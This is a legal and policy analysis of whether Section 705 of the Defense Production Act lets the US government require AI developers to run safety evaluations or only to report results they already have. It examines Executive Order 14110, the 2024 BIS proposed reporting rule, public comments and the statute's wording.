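# Whether the Defense Production Act's survey power can compel AI developers to run evaluations

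## What are Section 705 and an AI evaluation?

The Defense Production Act, a United States law passed in 1950 early in the Korean War, gives the President powers over private industry for national defense. Section 705 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4555) lets the President require companies to answer questions, produce records and admit inspectors. In practice the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, exercises this power, mostly to study industries that matter to the military. In 2024 the Commerce Department used it to collect safety test results from AI developers, under a 2023 executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

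A developer can report a test result only if somebody has run the test, so it matters whether Section 705 lets the government order testing as well as reporting.

### The Act and its three surviving titles

The Act began with seven titles, and three remain. Congress let the other four lapse by the middle of 1953, according to *Mission Critical* (Nicastro, 2024), a Congressional Research Service analyst's testimony to a House subcommittee. Those four titles contained the powers to requisition property, set wages and prices, settle labor disputes and control credit.

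Most people mean Title I when they talk about "invoking" the Act. It lets the President require a company to accept a government contract, called a rated order, and perform it ahead of its other work. A company must put DX-rated orders before DO-rated orders, and both before its ordinary business. The Defense Department places about 300,000 rated orders a year, according to Nicastro, so most of them are routine procurement. Title I also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities, a much broader power that Presidents have rarely used since the Korean War.

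Title III lets the President offer loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and other aid to companies whose products the military needs. Outside an emergency, the President must first certify in writing that the product is essential to national defense and that American industry would not otherwise supply it in time. The aid must also be the most cost-effective practical way to meet the need.

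Title VII, headed "General Provisions", holds the rest of the Act: the definitions, the rules for voluntary agreements among companies, the President's power to block certain corporate transactions, the clause that makes most of the Act expire, and Section 705. Section 705's information power supports the other titles, because officials cannot sensibly decide which factory should get a rated order, or which supplier needs a loan, without knowing what each can do. The policy statement at the front of the U.S. Congress's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* calls on the agencies that buy for the military to keep assessing whether domestic industry could meet their needs. In 2003 Congress added a sentence to Section 705 confirming that the power extends to studies of this type, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*.

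In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make the AI company Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) interpreted the threat as relying on Title I and called it an enormous escalation from the 2023 order, which had relied on Title VII and required only reports. The Act defines "national defense" broadly, including energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, but lawyers disagree about how far its powers extend to AI.

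### From the President to BIS

The Act gives its powers to the President, and Presidents delegate them by executive order. Executive Order 13603, issued by President Obama in March 2012, largely set the current pattern. It lets the head of each agency with duties under the Act use the general powers of Title VII, including Section 705, and delegate them further. The Secretary of Commerce has delegated the Section 705 power to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls and the main system of rated orders.

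BIS uses Section 705 mainly for industrial-base surveys, which are compulsory questionnaires about matters such as a company's production capacity, suppliers, workforce and research spending. In November 2026, for example, the War and Commerce departments announced that BIS would survey about 500 manufacturing entities, according to a War Department release carried by Newsroom America. The survey is meant to identify which costs, delays and qualification rules hold back additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) in the defense industry.

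President Trump amended the 2012 order twice in 2026. According to the local news report *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026), the September amendment divides energy powers between the Interior and Energy departments. It also delegates Section 101, the core of Title I, to the secretaries of Interior, Commerce and Energy. None of this appears to change how Section 705 authority is delegated to BIS.

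### Whether the Act is in force

The Defense Production Act is in force, but most of it expires on a fixed date unless Congress extends it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950. Congress has sometimes been late, and the Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025.

Since that second lapse, Congress has passed only short extensions of the Act. A law of November 2025 moved the end date to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December, the annual defense authorization act moved it to September 30, 2026, according to the updated *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Accounts of the Act from the spring of 2026 do not cover the next extension, which came in H.R. 6500, a bill about trade with Africa whose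 text the Senate replaced with a stopgap funding law. Section 2004 of the new text, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2026), changes the Act's termination date to December 11, 2026. The President signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

As of December 5, 2026, the Act is in force but expires in six days. Stopgap government funding runs out the same day as the Act, so any further extension may well be included in the next funding bill. A separate House bill would extend the Act by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

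If Congress misses the date, it is unclear whether Section 705 would remain in force. Its opening sentence gives the President the information power "while this chapter is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter", which on its face extends the power to December 2028. But the termination clause, 50 U.S.C. 4564(a), ends most of the Act on the fixed date, and the Congressional Research Service lists only four exempt sections: 4514, 4557, 4558 and 4565. Section 705, codified as Section 4555, is not on the list, and a note beneath it in the U.S. Code refers to 4564(a) for its termination. Read literally, the termination clause would end Section 705 on the day its two extra years were due to begin.

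A lawyer for the government would answer that courts try not to read statutes in a way that leaves words without effect. The phrase about two further years can only apply after the Act has ended, so it would have no effect if Section 705 expired with the rest of the Act. None of the amendments that the Code lists for the section added the phrase, so it seems to date from 1950, and Congress has kept it through every renewal. A lawyer for a company would point to the list of exceptions, arguing that Congress knew how to keep a section in force past the end date because it did so for four of them, and that it has repeatedly reset the date without adding Section 705.

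One reading gives effect to both provisions. The next section of the Act, 50 U.S.C. 4556, preserves lawsuits and prosecutions over anything a company did before the Act ended. The government would need records and testimony to bring those cases, and could use the two extra years to get them. Under this reading, BIS could still pursue a company that had ignored a survey sent before December 11. It would have a much weaker legal basis for a new survey of AI developers, because Section 705 ties the power to enforcing and administering the Act, and little of the Act would be left to administer. This reading seems the most defensible, but a developer would take a risk by relying on it. Willful refusal to comply with Section 705 is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

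### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. For example, a developer might test whether its new model can break into a company's computer network without human help.

The testers begin by choosing a version of the model. A developer usually has several, such as one fresh from its initial training, one trained further to refuse harmful requests, and perhaps one with extra filters around it. The choice matters because a model that refuses to attempt the break-in will score zero, which shows that the refusals work but very little about what the model could do if somebody got around them.

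Next they need tasks. For this test they might build 50 simulated networks, each with a protected file that the model has to retrieve. Then they settle the conditions: the wording of the instructions, the software tools the model may use, how long it may work and how many attempts it gets. Nobody runs the model until these steps are done. Each run leaves a transcript of what the model did, which someone has to score. Scoring is easy when a program can check whether the model retrieved the file, and harder when an expert has to read the output, such as a plan for a laboratory procedure. Finally, someone writes up the score and the test conditions.

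The conditions can change the answer by a large factor. If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a task, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A report could truthfully give either the 5%, which tells an official how often the model succeeds, or the 40%, which is more useful to an official worried about an attacker who keeps trying.

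Some evaluations need people as well as computers. To find out whether a model helps novices do something dangerous, researchers may recruit volunteers, give half of them access to the model and compare how the two groups perform. Red-team testing, in which testers attack a model to find flaws, dangerous capabilities and ways to misuse it, depends even more on human effort, because the findings vary with the testers' skill and time. In all these cases, the result does not exist until someone has done the work, so a developer that has never run the network test has no score to hand over.

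### Existing, compiled and new information

The legal argument turns on what a company would have to do in order to answer a demand.

Existing information means facts or documents the company already has. If a developer finished the network evaluation in March and wrote a report, that report is existing information, and the company can answer a demand for it by sending a copy.

Compiled information means answers that a company can produce by searching, sorting, calculating or estimating from what it already knows. For example, BIS might ask how many of a developer's models had exceeded a certain score in the past two years. Even if nobody at the company had ever counted, an employee could work out the number from old reports in an afternoon, without running a model.

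New information means facts that nobody has until someone runs a test, experiment or measurement. If a developer has never tested whether its model can help design a pathogen, the model's score on such a test is new information because it isn't in any of the company's files.

A testing mandate is a legal order that requires a developer to run specified evaluations. It differs from an order to report results because the developer must produce new information. The question is whether Section 705 authorizes such a mandate.

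Compiled information is sometimes hard to tell from new information. A developer may have kept thousands of transcripts from earlier tests without checking them for attempts at deception. Checking them would take a lot of work, but the answer would count as compiled information because the company already has everything needed to produce it. An engineer's honest estimate of how a model would do on a test that nobody has run is also compiled information. Information is new if someone has to run the model on fresh tasks to get it.

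A government lawyer might dispute that last step. The developer already has the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, so the lawyer could argue that an evaluation is only a long calculation from existing data and belongs with compiled information. This argument has some force, since a computer with the same weights and settings can in principle reproduce a model's output exactly. But by the same reasoning, a carmaker would already know how a new car will fare in a crash because it owns the car. The weights are what the evaluation tests, and the score also depends on tasks, tools and numbers of attempts that nobody has yet chosen.

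## Did the 2023 order and the 2024 proposed rule require tests or only reports?

On the best reading, both the 2023 order and the 2024 proposed rule required only reports. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required AI developers to report the results of red-team testing. One of its clauses is loose enough that a government lawyer could have read it as requiring the tests too, and the Bureau of Industry and Security copied that wording into its proposed rule in September 2024.

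### The wording of the order

Section 4.2(a)(i) of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". A dual-use foundation model is, roughly, a large general-purpose model that could pose serious security risks. Companies had to provide ongoing "information, reports, or records" about their training plans, the ownership of their model weights, their security measures and their red-team testing.

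The order contained a permanent rule and an interim rule on red-team testing. The permanent rule required companies to provide results for "any developed dual-use foundation model" from "relevant AI red-team testing", which was to be "based on guidance developed by NIST". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, had not yet written this guidance. Until it did, the interim rule required companies to report "the results of any red-team testing that the company has conducted" in four areas: making biological weapons easier for non-state actors to obtain, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

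The interim rule plainly covers only existing information, since a company that had conducted no tests had no results to include.

The permanent rule is harder to interpret. It omits the words "has conducted", and "any" now modifies the model instead of the testing, which suggests that every developed model should have results. Lawyers often presume that different words in neighboring provisions have different meanings. A government lawyer could therefore have argued that once NIST issued its guidance, developers would have to test each model according to it, because otherwise they would have no results to provide.

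The rest of the order makes this argument look weak. Section 4.2 requires companies to "provide" information, and its next subsection calls all of these duties "reporting requirements". The order says NIST's guidelines are meant "to enable" developers to conduct red-team tests, which would be an odd way to describe the terms of a compulsory test. In Section 4.4, Biden also asked the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend rules, including "requirements for safety evaluations", for models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. He would have had little reason to ask for this if Section 4.2 already required evaluations.

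A simpler explanation for the difference in wording is that companies needed to know which tests counted as "relevant", and the list of four areas identified those tests until NIST's guidance could replace it. On this reading, the change from the interim rule to the permanent one would affect which tests a company reported but would not require it to run any. An awkward consequence is that, after NIST issued its guidance, a company that tested its models by some other method could have argued that it had nothing to report.

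Accounts from the time differed on whether the order required tests. The trade publication ExecutiveGov (2023) reported that the order required developers to "conduct and disclose" safety tests. Three months later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that officials had used the Act to make developers "report vital information, especially AI safety test results". The fact sheet is better evidence, because officials were publicizing their achievements in it and would hardly have left out a testing mandate.

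### The January 2024 survey

BIS sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. NIST's guidelines were not due until late July, so the order's interim rule applied, and it called only for the results of tests that companies had conducted.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo likewise announced that companies would have to provide information on the safety testing being done on their products, according to the law firm Akin Gump (*White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government*, 2024). Developers had agreed on broad categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard (Boak, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, 2024). A company could therefore decide which tests to run and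 how.

Later complaints from a trade association, the Software & Information Industry Association, give some idea of the questions. SIIA (2024) comments on questions about performance benchmarks, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, the role of outside evaluators and the idea of a "pause" in development or deployment. The association wanted more room for explanatory answers. For instance, outside evaluators are not usually in a position to decide whether a model is fit for release, so a question that assumed they were would be hard to answer accurately. A company could answer questions like these from what it already knew about its own practices.

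By the order's first anniversary, companies had reported red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The leading developers were already running safety tests and had promised to share some results voluntarily. BIS apparently never had to decide publicly what to require of a company that had no test results.

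### How the proposed rule would have worked

*Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes the survey as a pilot. It announced a proposed rule that would have made the reporting regular. The rule, which would have added section 702.7 to BIS's survey regulations, appeared in the Federal Register on September 11, 2024.

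The rule would have applied to any company that conducted a training run of more than 10²⁶ computational operations, or planned to within six months. BIS believed this threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time. The rule also covered companies acquiring a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second and fast enough connections between its machines. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days.

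Every quarter, a covered company would have notified BIS by email of the training runs and clusters it planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. If BIS considered an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to revise it, and BIS could send the revision back with another 14-day deadline. The company would have 7 days to answer clarifying questions, unless BIS extended the deadline. A company that stopped all covered activity would still have to confirm each quarter, for seven quarters, that it had none.

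BIS's questions had to address four topics but "may not be limited to" them. The first three repeat the order's topics almost word for word, and the fourth is a catch-all for "other information" about safety, reliability and national security risks. BIS attributed all four to Section 4.2(a)(i) of the order, although that section lists only three. BIS would have written the questions later and sent them directly to each company, so nobody could tell from the rule exactly what they would be. The open list widens the range of subjects a company must answer questions about, but it doesn't require the company to run experiments.

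The wording on red-team tests is more troublesome. In the preamble, where an agency explains its reasons, BIS wrote that it needed to know how companies "have tested" their models and what dangerous capabilities they "have identified". It also repeated the order's interim language about testing "that the company has conducted". But in the text of the rule, BIS used the wording of the order's permanent rule and left out the reference to NIST. Companies would have to report a developed model's performance in "relevant AI red-team testing", but the text didn't use NIST's guidance to define "relevant" or include the words "has conducted" to limit the duty to existing results.

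In its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, asked BIS to restore the missing words and refer to NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of dual-use models. It wanted results on hazards such as bioweapons and self-replication wherever a developer "has conducted relevant evaluations". METR wanted the rule to name the hazards that mattered, as the order had, and does not seem to have suspected BIS of trying to order tests.

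Only the text of a final rule would have bound companies, but courts often consult the preamble when the text is unclear. BIS's preamble discussed tests that companies had already run, and its press release described reports on the "outcomes from red-teaming efforts". A court would probably have interpreted the rule as requiring companies to report on tests they had already run, not to run new ones.

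### A developer with no results

Suppose a developer finishes training a covered model without running any red-team tests, and BIS asks for its results on biological weapons. The developer could reply that it has run none, and that would truthfully answer the question. BIS could then ask why the developer had not tested the model, whether it planned to, and what its engineers expected a test to find. The developer would have to answer these questions because it could do so from what its staff already knew.

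BIS might have tried to press the developer to run the test by treating its answer as incomplete. The rule does not define "incomplete", so an official who thought a responsible developer should have results could have sent the answer back, waited 14 days and sent it back again. The developer would then have had to choose between running the test and risking a penalty. But in the ordinary sense, an answer is incomplete when it leaves out something the company could have provided, and this developer had left out nothing.

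The deadlines also suit paperwork better than testing. A developer might be able to run an automated benchmark in 14 days, but could hardly complete a study with human volunteers. BIS proposed the same schedule for every question, including those about red-team results.

Companies would also have had to notify BIS of some training runs months before they began. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer, even if the model did not exist yet. BIS must have expected at least some of the first answers to contain no test results. The proposed rule seems to allow for this, since it required companies to report results only for "developed" models.

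A question about a specific test would have been a harder case. METR suggested that BIS ask for a model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, and its success rate on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. If a developer has never run Cybench, its model's score is new information, even if the developer could easily obtain it. METR's suggested wording covered tests the company "has conducted", so the developer could have replied that it had not run Cybench.

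Other safety groups wanted fuller reports. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, Chaudhry (2024) asked BIS to collect the raw data from red-team exercises, along with unusual results and anonymous profiles of the testers. Chaudhry argued that companies usually report averages, which can hide a rare but catastrophic result, and that a test by people who know little biology may give false reassurance about biological weapons. Companies would have had to hand over much more, but only from tests they had already run. The institute also wanted companies to report unforeseen behavior within a week of discovering it, a duty that would likewise apply only after they had found such behavior.

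The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, asked for even more. MIRI (2024) proposed that BIS request the results of dangerous capability evaluations in seven areas, including autonomous replication and the acceleration of AI research, for "current or planned" models, together with the companies' internal forecasts. A company cannot have test results for a model it has only planned, so the request makes the most sense as asking for whatever evidence the company has, which might be a forecast or tests of an earlier version.

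### What the burden estimate implies

BIS estimated that the rule would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year and expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. For 15 companies, that averages about 333 hours each per year, or 83 per quarter, which is roughly two weeks of full-time work for one employee. Those hours have to cover the notices and the answers on all four topics, including cybersecurity and computing clusters.

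That allowance would not cover a testing requirement. Five testers working full time for two weeks would spend 400 hours, more than a company's share for the whole year, before anyone had written a report. If only five companies qualified and the total stayed at 5,000 hours, each would have 1,000 hours a year, enough for some modest testing. But BIS gave no sign that it had counted any testing, and its estimate does not include the cost of computing power or outside experts.

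Industry groups thought the estimate was too low even for reporting. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) wrote that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work involved. SIIA agreed, based on its members' experience. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also consulted its members and explained that a report would need contributions from the teams that manage computing hardware, build models, run evaluations, forecast demand and give legal advice. The Chamber mistakenly treated 333 hours as the most that BIS expected any company to spend. If 5,000 hours is a fixed total, fewer companies means more hours for each.

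These complaints make the estimate less useful as evidence, because an agency that misjudged the work of writing reports might also have overlooked the work of running tests. It is more telling that none of the three trade groups complained that their members would have to run new tests, which would have cost far more than filling in a quarterly questionnaire. The groups had strong reasons to list every burden the rule might impose, and they did object to its frequency, its deadlines and the security of email.

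### Objections to the government's authority

Most legal criticism of the order and the rule was about using the Defense Production Act to regulate AI at all. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, urged BIS to withdraw the rule. It argued that the Act is an emergency power, that AI is not an emergency, and that BIS was expanding oversight into areas where it lacked clear authority. It also objected that the reporting would be "ongoing and indefinite".

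The government had mostly used Section 705 for one-off studies that ended in a long report about an industry, as Bullock (2024) explained in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*. BIS conducted one on artificial intelligence in 1994. The proposed rule, by contrast, had no end date. BIS wanted the answers to keep policymakers up to date, and it could change its questions as the technology changed. When President George H.W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he objected that using Section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in businesses.

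Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, nevertheless thought the rule lawful. Nothing in the Act requires a survey to end, and its definition of "national defense" is broad. Presidents of both parties had used the Act for purposes far removed from weapons production, including supplying California with natural gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis and stopping Chinese companies from acquiring American semiconductor firms. Bullock also quoted a 2021 paper by the former federal judge Jamie Baker, who considered Section 705 clearly written and strong but expected its use on AI companies to cause controversy.

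This is a good answer to the claim that the Act applies only to emergencies or military production. It is also persuasive on continuing reports, since it is hard to see why BIS could send the same survey every quarter but not announce it in advance. But the examples do little to show how much the government can demand under Section 705, because supplying gas and blocking acquisitions involved other powers in the Act. They show that Congress allowed the Act to serve many purposes, which leaves open whether a power to obtain information includes a power to make someone create it.

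Bullock did not claim that the proposed rule required developers to run tests. He described it as requiring little more of them than an occasional email, and he understood the red-team topic to cover the results of exercises "conducted". He was therefore defending compulsory reporting. BIS would have needed a different argument if it had used its freedom to change the questions to demand new tests.

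The developers did not challenge BIS's authority. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, clearer definitions and secure handling of its data. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce raised no legal objection either. The companies had already agreed to share similar information voluntarily, so they had little reason to oppose a reporting requirement. The lack of a challenge is almost no evidence of how they would have responded to an order to run tests.

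The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, supported the rule but thought it would leave an important gap. Its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) urged Congress to authorize the reporting explicitly. It also warned that companies might still rush to release models "without sufficient safety testing", and that only required safety measures or clearer legal liability would change their incentives. The warning makes sense only if a company could have complied with the rule while testing too little.

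### The end of the order and the rule

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). He considered the reporting requirement too burdensome and harmful to innovation, according to the news site CIO Dive. The site called his new executive order on AI security in June 2026 a "striking about-face".

BIS does not appear to have finalized its rule or formally withdrawn it. Because a proposed rule is not binding, developers never had to follow the quarterly schedule. Revoking the 2023 order ended the President's instruction to collect red-team results, but it did not change Section 705 or the 2012 order under which BIS uses that power. BIS sent the January 2024 survey without waiting for a new rule, and it could send AI developers another under the same statutory authority as long as the Act remains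 in force.

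## What does the text of Section 705 allow the government to demand?

Section 705 clearly lets the government demand information that a developer already has or can work out. It probably does not let the government order a developer to run an evaluation. The section is broad and does not say that the information must already exist, so the government could argue that it covers evaluations, but a narrower reading fits the rest of the section better.

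The exact wording of Section 705 matters because there are few court decisions about the Act. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker 2021) noted a "surprising lack of litigation" outside the provisions on foreign investment, with most of the leading cases dating from the 1950s. The wording also matters because, since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, courts have interpreted statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's view.

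### What each verb makes a company do

Subsection (a) gives the President five main powers over "any person", a term that includes corporations.

The most general power is to "obtain such information from" a person. In practice, an official asks a question and the company has to answer it. The phrase usually implies that the person already has the information, as when a police officer obtains a description from a witness. But people also use it for information the person still has to gather, as when a home buyer obtains a valuation from a surveyor, who has to visit the house first.

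The President may also "require such reports". A company would have to write a new document, although it may contain only facts the company already has. A developer could write a long report on its testing practices without running a model. Whether a duty to report on something includes a duty to investigate it depends on the context. For example, an accountant can report last year's sales from the books, but an engineer reporting on the condition of a bridge must inspect it.

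Of the five powers, only the power to require "the keeping of such records" plainly covers facts that don't exist yet. BIS could order a developer to log every evaluation it runs from next month onwards, keep the transcripts and hand them over at the end of the year. But a developer that ran no evaluations could comply by keeping an empty log.

Inspection is different because officials carry out most of it themselves. The company has to let them examine its "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". The thing they inspect must already exist, but they may discover something the owner didn't know, such as a crack in a boiler. Whether officials could use this power to test a model themselves is a separate question from whether they could make the developer test it.

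Finally, the President may "take the sworn testimony" of a person. A witness must answer truthfully from what he or she knows, which can include an engineer's estimate of how a model would do on a test it hasn't taken. But witnesses don't ordinarily have to run experiments to learn more.

### The case for a narrow reading

Courts often interpret a general term in a list by the words around it. In Section 705, "obtain information" appears alongside reports, records, inspections and testimony, which are all ways of getting facts from a person who has them or can record them. Neither "test" nor any synonym for it appears. A company's lawyer would conclude that the power to "obtain" information does not include making someone discover it.

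The rest of the section fits this reading. Before using the power, the government has to define the "investigation, inspection, or inquiry" it wants, and officials carry out all three. If somebody defies a subpoena, a federal court can order that person to testify, produce documents or both. Subsection (b) lets a company keep its original documents at its own offices if it sends a certified copy or agrees with the government about what they contain. A developer can certify a copy of a test report only if the report already exists.

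Subsection (b) also entitles witnesses to the fees they would receive in court, which is the only payment that Section 705 provides for. The section does not address the cost of a laboratory experiment, who would design it, or who would be liable if it went wrong. A further subsection, which Congress repealed in 1970, also dealt with people who had information and did not want to reveal it. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, it gave immunity from prosecution to individuals who had to testify or produce evidence after claiming their privilege against self-incrimination.

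Some of these points are weaker than they look. When someone defies a subpoena, a court can order them to testify or produce documents but not to write a new report, even though Section 705 plainly allows the government to require one. So the government can demand more than a court can order after a subpoena. The next section of the Act also lets the President ask a court to enforce any of the Act's provisions. Subsection (b) provides no money for testing, but it also provides none for long surveys, which companies have to complete at their own expense.

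A comparison with Title I is more persuasive. There, Congress explicitly let the President make companies do work by authorizing him to "require acceptance and performance" of contracts, which gives the company a customer. Section 705 contains no similar language. If officials could use it to order any work that produced information, they could get research for free that they would otherwise have to buy. For example, a defense agency that wanted a new alloy tested could send the manufacturer a survey asking for the results instead of paying a laboratory.

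In 1951, Congress amended Section 705 to make clear that the President could administer oaths, even though a power to take sworn testimony would seem to include that already. It would be surprising if the same Congress had left a much larger power, to order experiments, to be inferred from the word "obtain". This is only weak evidence against the government's reading, because legislators often clarify minor points and overlook major ones.

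### The case for a broad reading

The government's best starting point is the word "information". A model's score on a hacking test is information by any ordinary definition, and Congress could easily have limited the section to "existing information" or "information in the company's possession" but did not. But the word defines only what the government may receive, and what the company must do to produce it depends on the section's verbs.

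The government has a better argument from Section 705's references to reports and records. Complying with a demand for either can require a company to create a new document, so a developer could not refuse just because the answer was not already in its files. But this does not show that the developer must run experiments to produce information for a report.

The government might also rely on the phrase "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", which comes before the verbs and describes how the President may make a demand. BIS can therefore send a questionnaire by letter or email without first issuing a subpoena or a regulation. Whichever method BIS uses, a company's duties still depend on the verbs.

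Section 705 lets the President demand whatever information, reports and the like "may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion". This gives him a lot of freedom to decide which companies to ask, what to ask them and how much detail to require, and a court would be reluctant to second-guess those choices. But his discretion covers only the kinds of demand that the section's verbs already allow. The word "appropriate" would not let BIS confiscate a developer's computer chips, for example, even if BIS decided that was the best way to learn about them.

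Ordinary measurements pose a harder problem for the narrow reading. Suppose BIS asks a steelmaker how many tons of armor plate are in its warehouse, and nobody has counted recently. Someone would have to count, so the answer would, strictly speaking, be new information. Yet it would be absurd if the steelmaker could reply that it didn't know and had no duty to find out. A rule that Section 705 never covers new information would therefore be too strict.

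Now suppose BIS asks how much armor plate the mill could make in a month at full capacity. The manager can estimate this from the size of the furnaces and the number of shifts. It would be very odd to read Section 705 as allowing BIS to make the mill run at full capacity for a month to get a more accurate answer. BIS would be ordering the company to operate its business in a particular way, even if it only wanted a number.

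Most evaluations are more like running a steel mill than counting its stock. They take staff time and computing power, and the score depends on how the testers set up the test, whereas two careful people counting the same pile of steel should get the same number. But the difference is one of degree. The government would have its best textual argument for requiring a short public benchmark that a developer could run automatically in an afternoon, on settings BIS had specified, because that would be much more like counting.

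People who describe Section 705 as a broad power are generally thinking of its use to collect information. Baker, for instance, thought it could be as important for AI as Title I or the government's power to review foreign investments, and proposed using it to collect information about AI research and to forecast milestones and breakthroughs. Officials could do this using developers' answers about their plans, staff and computing power. Baker did not discuss ordering a company to run a test.

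Baker expected the most controversy over commercial AI companies, many of which had never been part of the defense industry, and listed six likely legal challenges to new uses of the Act. These include claims that a use has no real connection to national defense, does not follow the statute, or violates the First, Fourth or Fifth Amendment. Baker preferred to settle the Act's limits by amendment rather than litigation, and warned that many judges will not look beyond the text when its language is plain. If so, the government would have a serious problem, because the text does not mention testing.

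*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, similarly describes Section 705 as giving the President broad authority to collect information. It suggests that the government could in theory use the section to justify many ways of tracking AI hardware and the development of new models, but concludes that a full system for tracking and licensing advanced AI would almost certainly need new legislation.

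### The demand must help administer the Act

The government may use its Section 705 powers only for "the enforcement or the administration" of the Act and the rules and orders made under it. The information it demands must help officials do something the Act provides for, so general usefulness to national security is not enough.

This is often easy to show. In October 2026, for example, the administration announced plans to spend up to $150 million of Title III money on American oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Asking refiners about their storage and spare capacity would plainly help officials decide how to spend the money.

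The connection is less obvious when BIS wants to know whether an AI model could help a novice make a pathogen. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argues that the Act exists to ensure that essential goods are available for national defense. On this view, the 2023 order's demands for information were unlawful because they had no connection with producing, stockpiling or buying anything. Officials wanted to know about a product's dangers and had no plan to order more of it.

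Before 2003, a company might have argued that a general study of its industry did not help administer any particular part of the Act. Congress made that argument harder to sustain that year by confirming that the President may use Section 705 to obtain information "in order to perform industry studies". Such a study is now a sufficient purpose in itself, so officials do not need to have a specific contract or loan in mind.

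The 2003 sentence does not, however, add to what a company must do. Congress used the same verb as in the original sentence, "obtain", and gave the government the job of assessing the industry, using information that companies supply. If anything, this slightly favors the narrow reading.

The word "capabilities" is also somewhat ambiguous. The sentence refers to the capabilities of the "industrial base", which normally means things like how many shells or engines the country's factories can make. AI researchers use the same word for what a model can do. The two meanings overlap for a model the armed forces buy, since a study of whether the AI industry can support the military would have to consider whether its models work reliably. A test of whether a model helps terrorists make a weapon fits the sentence less well, because it measures a danger the industry may create.

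The government would have two answers. The first is that the 2003 sentence only gives an example of what the power "includes", so a demand outside it may still help administer the Act in some other way. The second is that Congress declared in the Act's opening policy statement that the government should use the Act's powers "to reduce the vulnerability of the United States to terrorist attacks". The Act's definition of "national defense" also covers the protection of critical infrastructure, which includes computer systems. A model that can break into a power company's network is clearly relevant to protecting that infrastructure.

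These answers make a reporting requirement defensible, especially for hacking, but they give less support to a testing mandate. A policy statement can help a court decide what the government may use its powers for, but it doesn't create new powers. A developer could accept that BIS had a proper reason to ask about biological weapons and still deny that BIS could make it run an experiment to find the answer.

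### When nobody has the data

Congress also told the President to issue regulations that let officials use Section 705 only after someone with the proper authority has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry. The government must also first make sure that "no adequate and authoritative data are available" from a federal agency or another responsible agency.

If nobody has tested a model for a particular danger, no agency can have the results, so the government could easily satisfy the requirement that the data not already be available from an agency. It might also argue that Congress included this requirement because it wanted officials to use Section 705 to fill gaps in what the government knows, and that a fact nobody knows is the biggest such gap.

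This argument doesn't work. The requirement is there so that companies don't have to give the government information it already has. It limits when officials may use the power and does not expand what they may do with it. Similarly, a library might let readers request a book from another city only if none of its own branches has a copy. A book that nobody has written meets that condition, but the library in the other city doesn't have to write it.

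The requirement could make a testing mandate harder to defend in some cases. Several developers have voluntarily let government researchers test their models. If an agency already had good results for a model, BIS would have to explain why those results were not adequate before demanding more. It could probably do so if the developer had since changed the model or the earlier test had covered a different danger.

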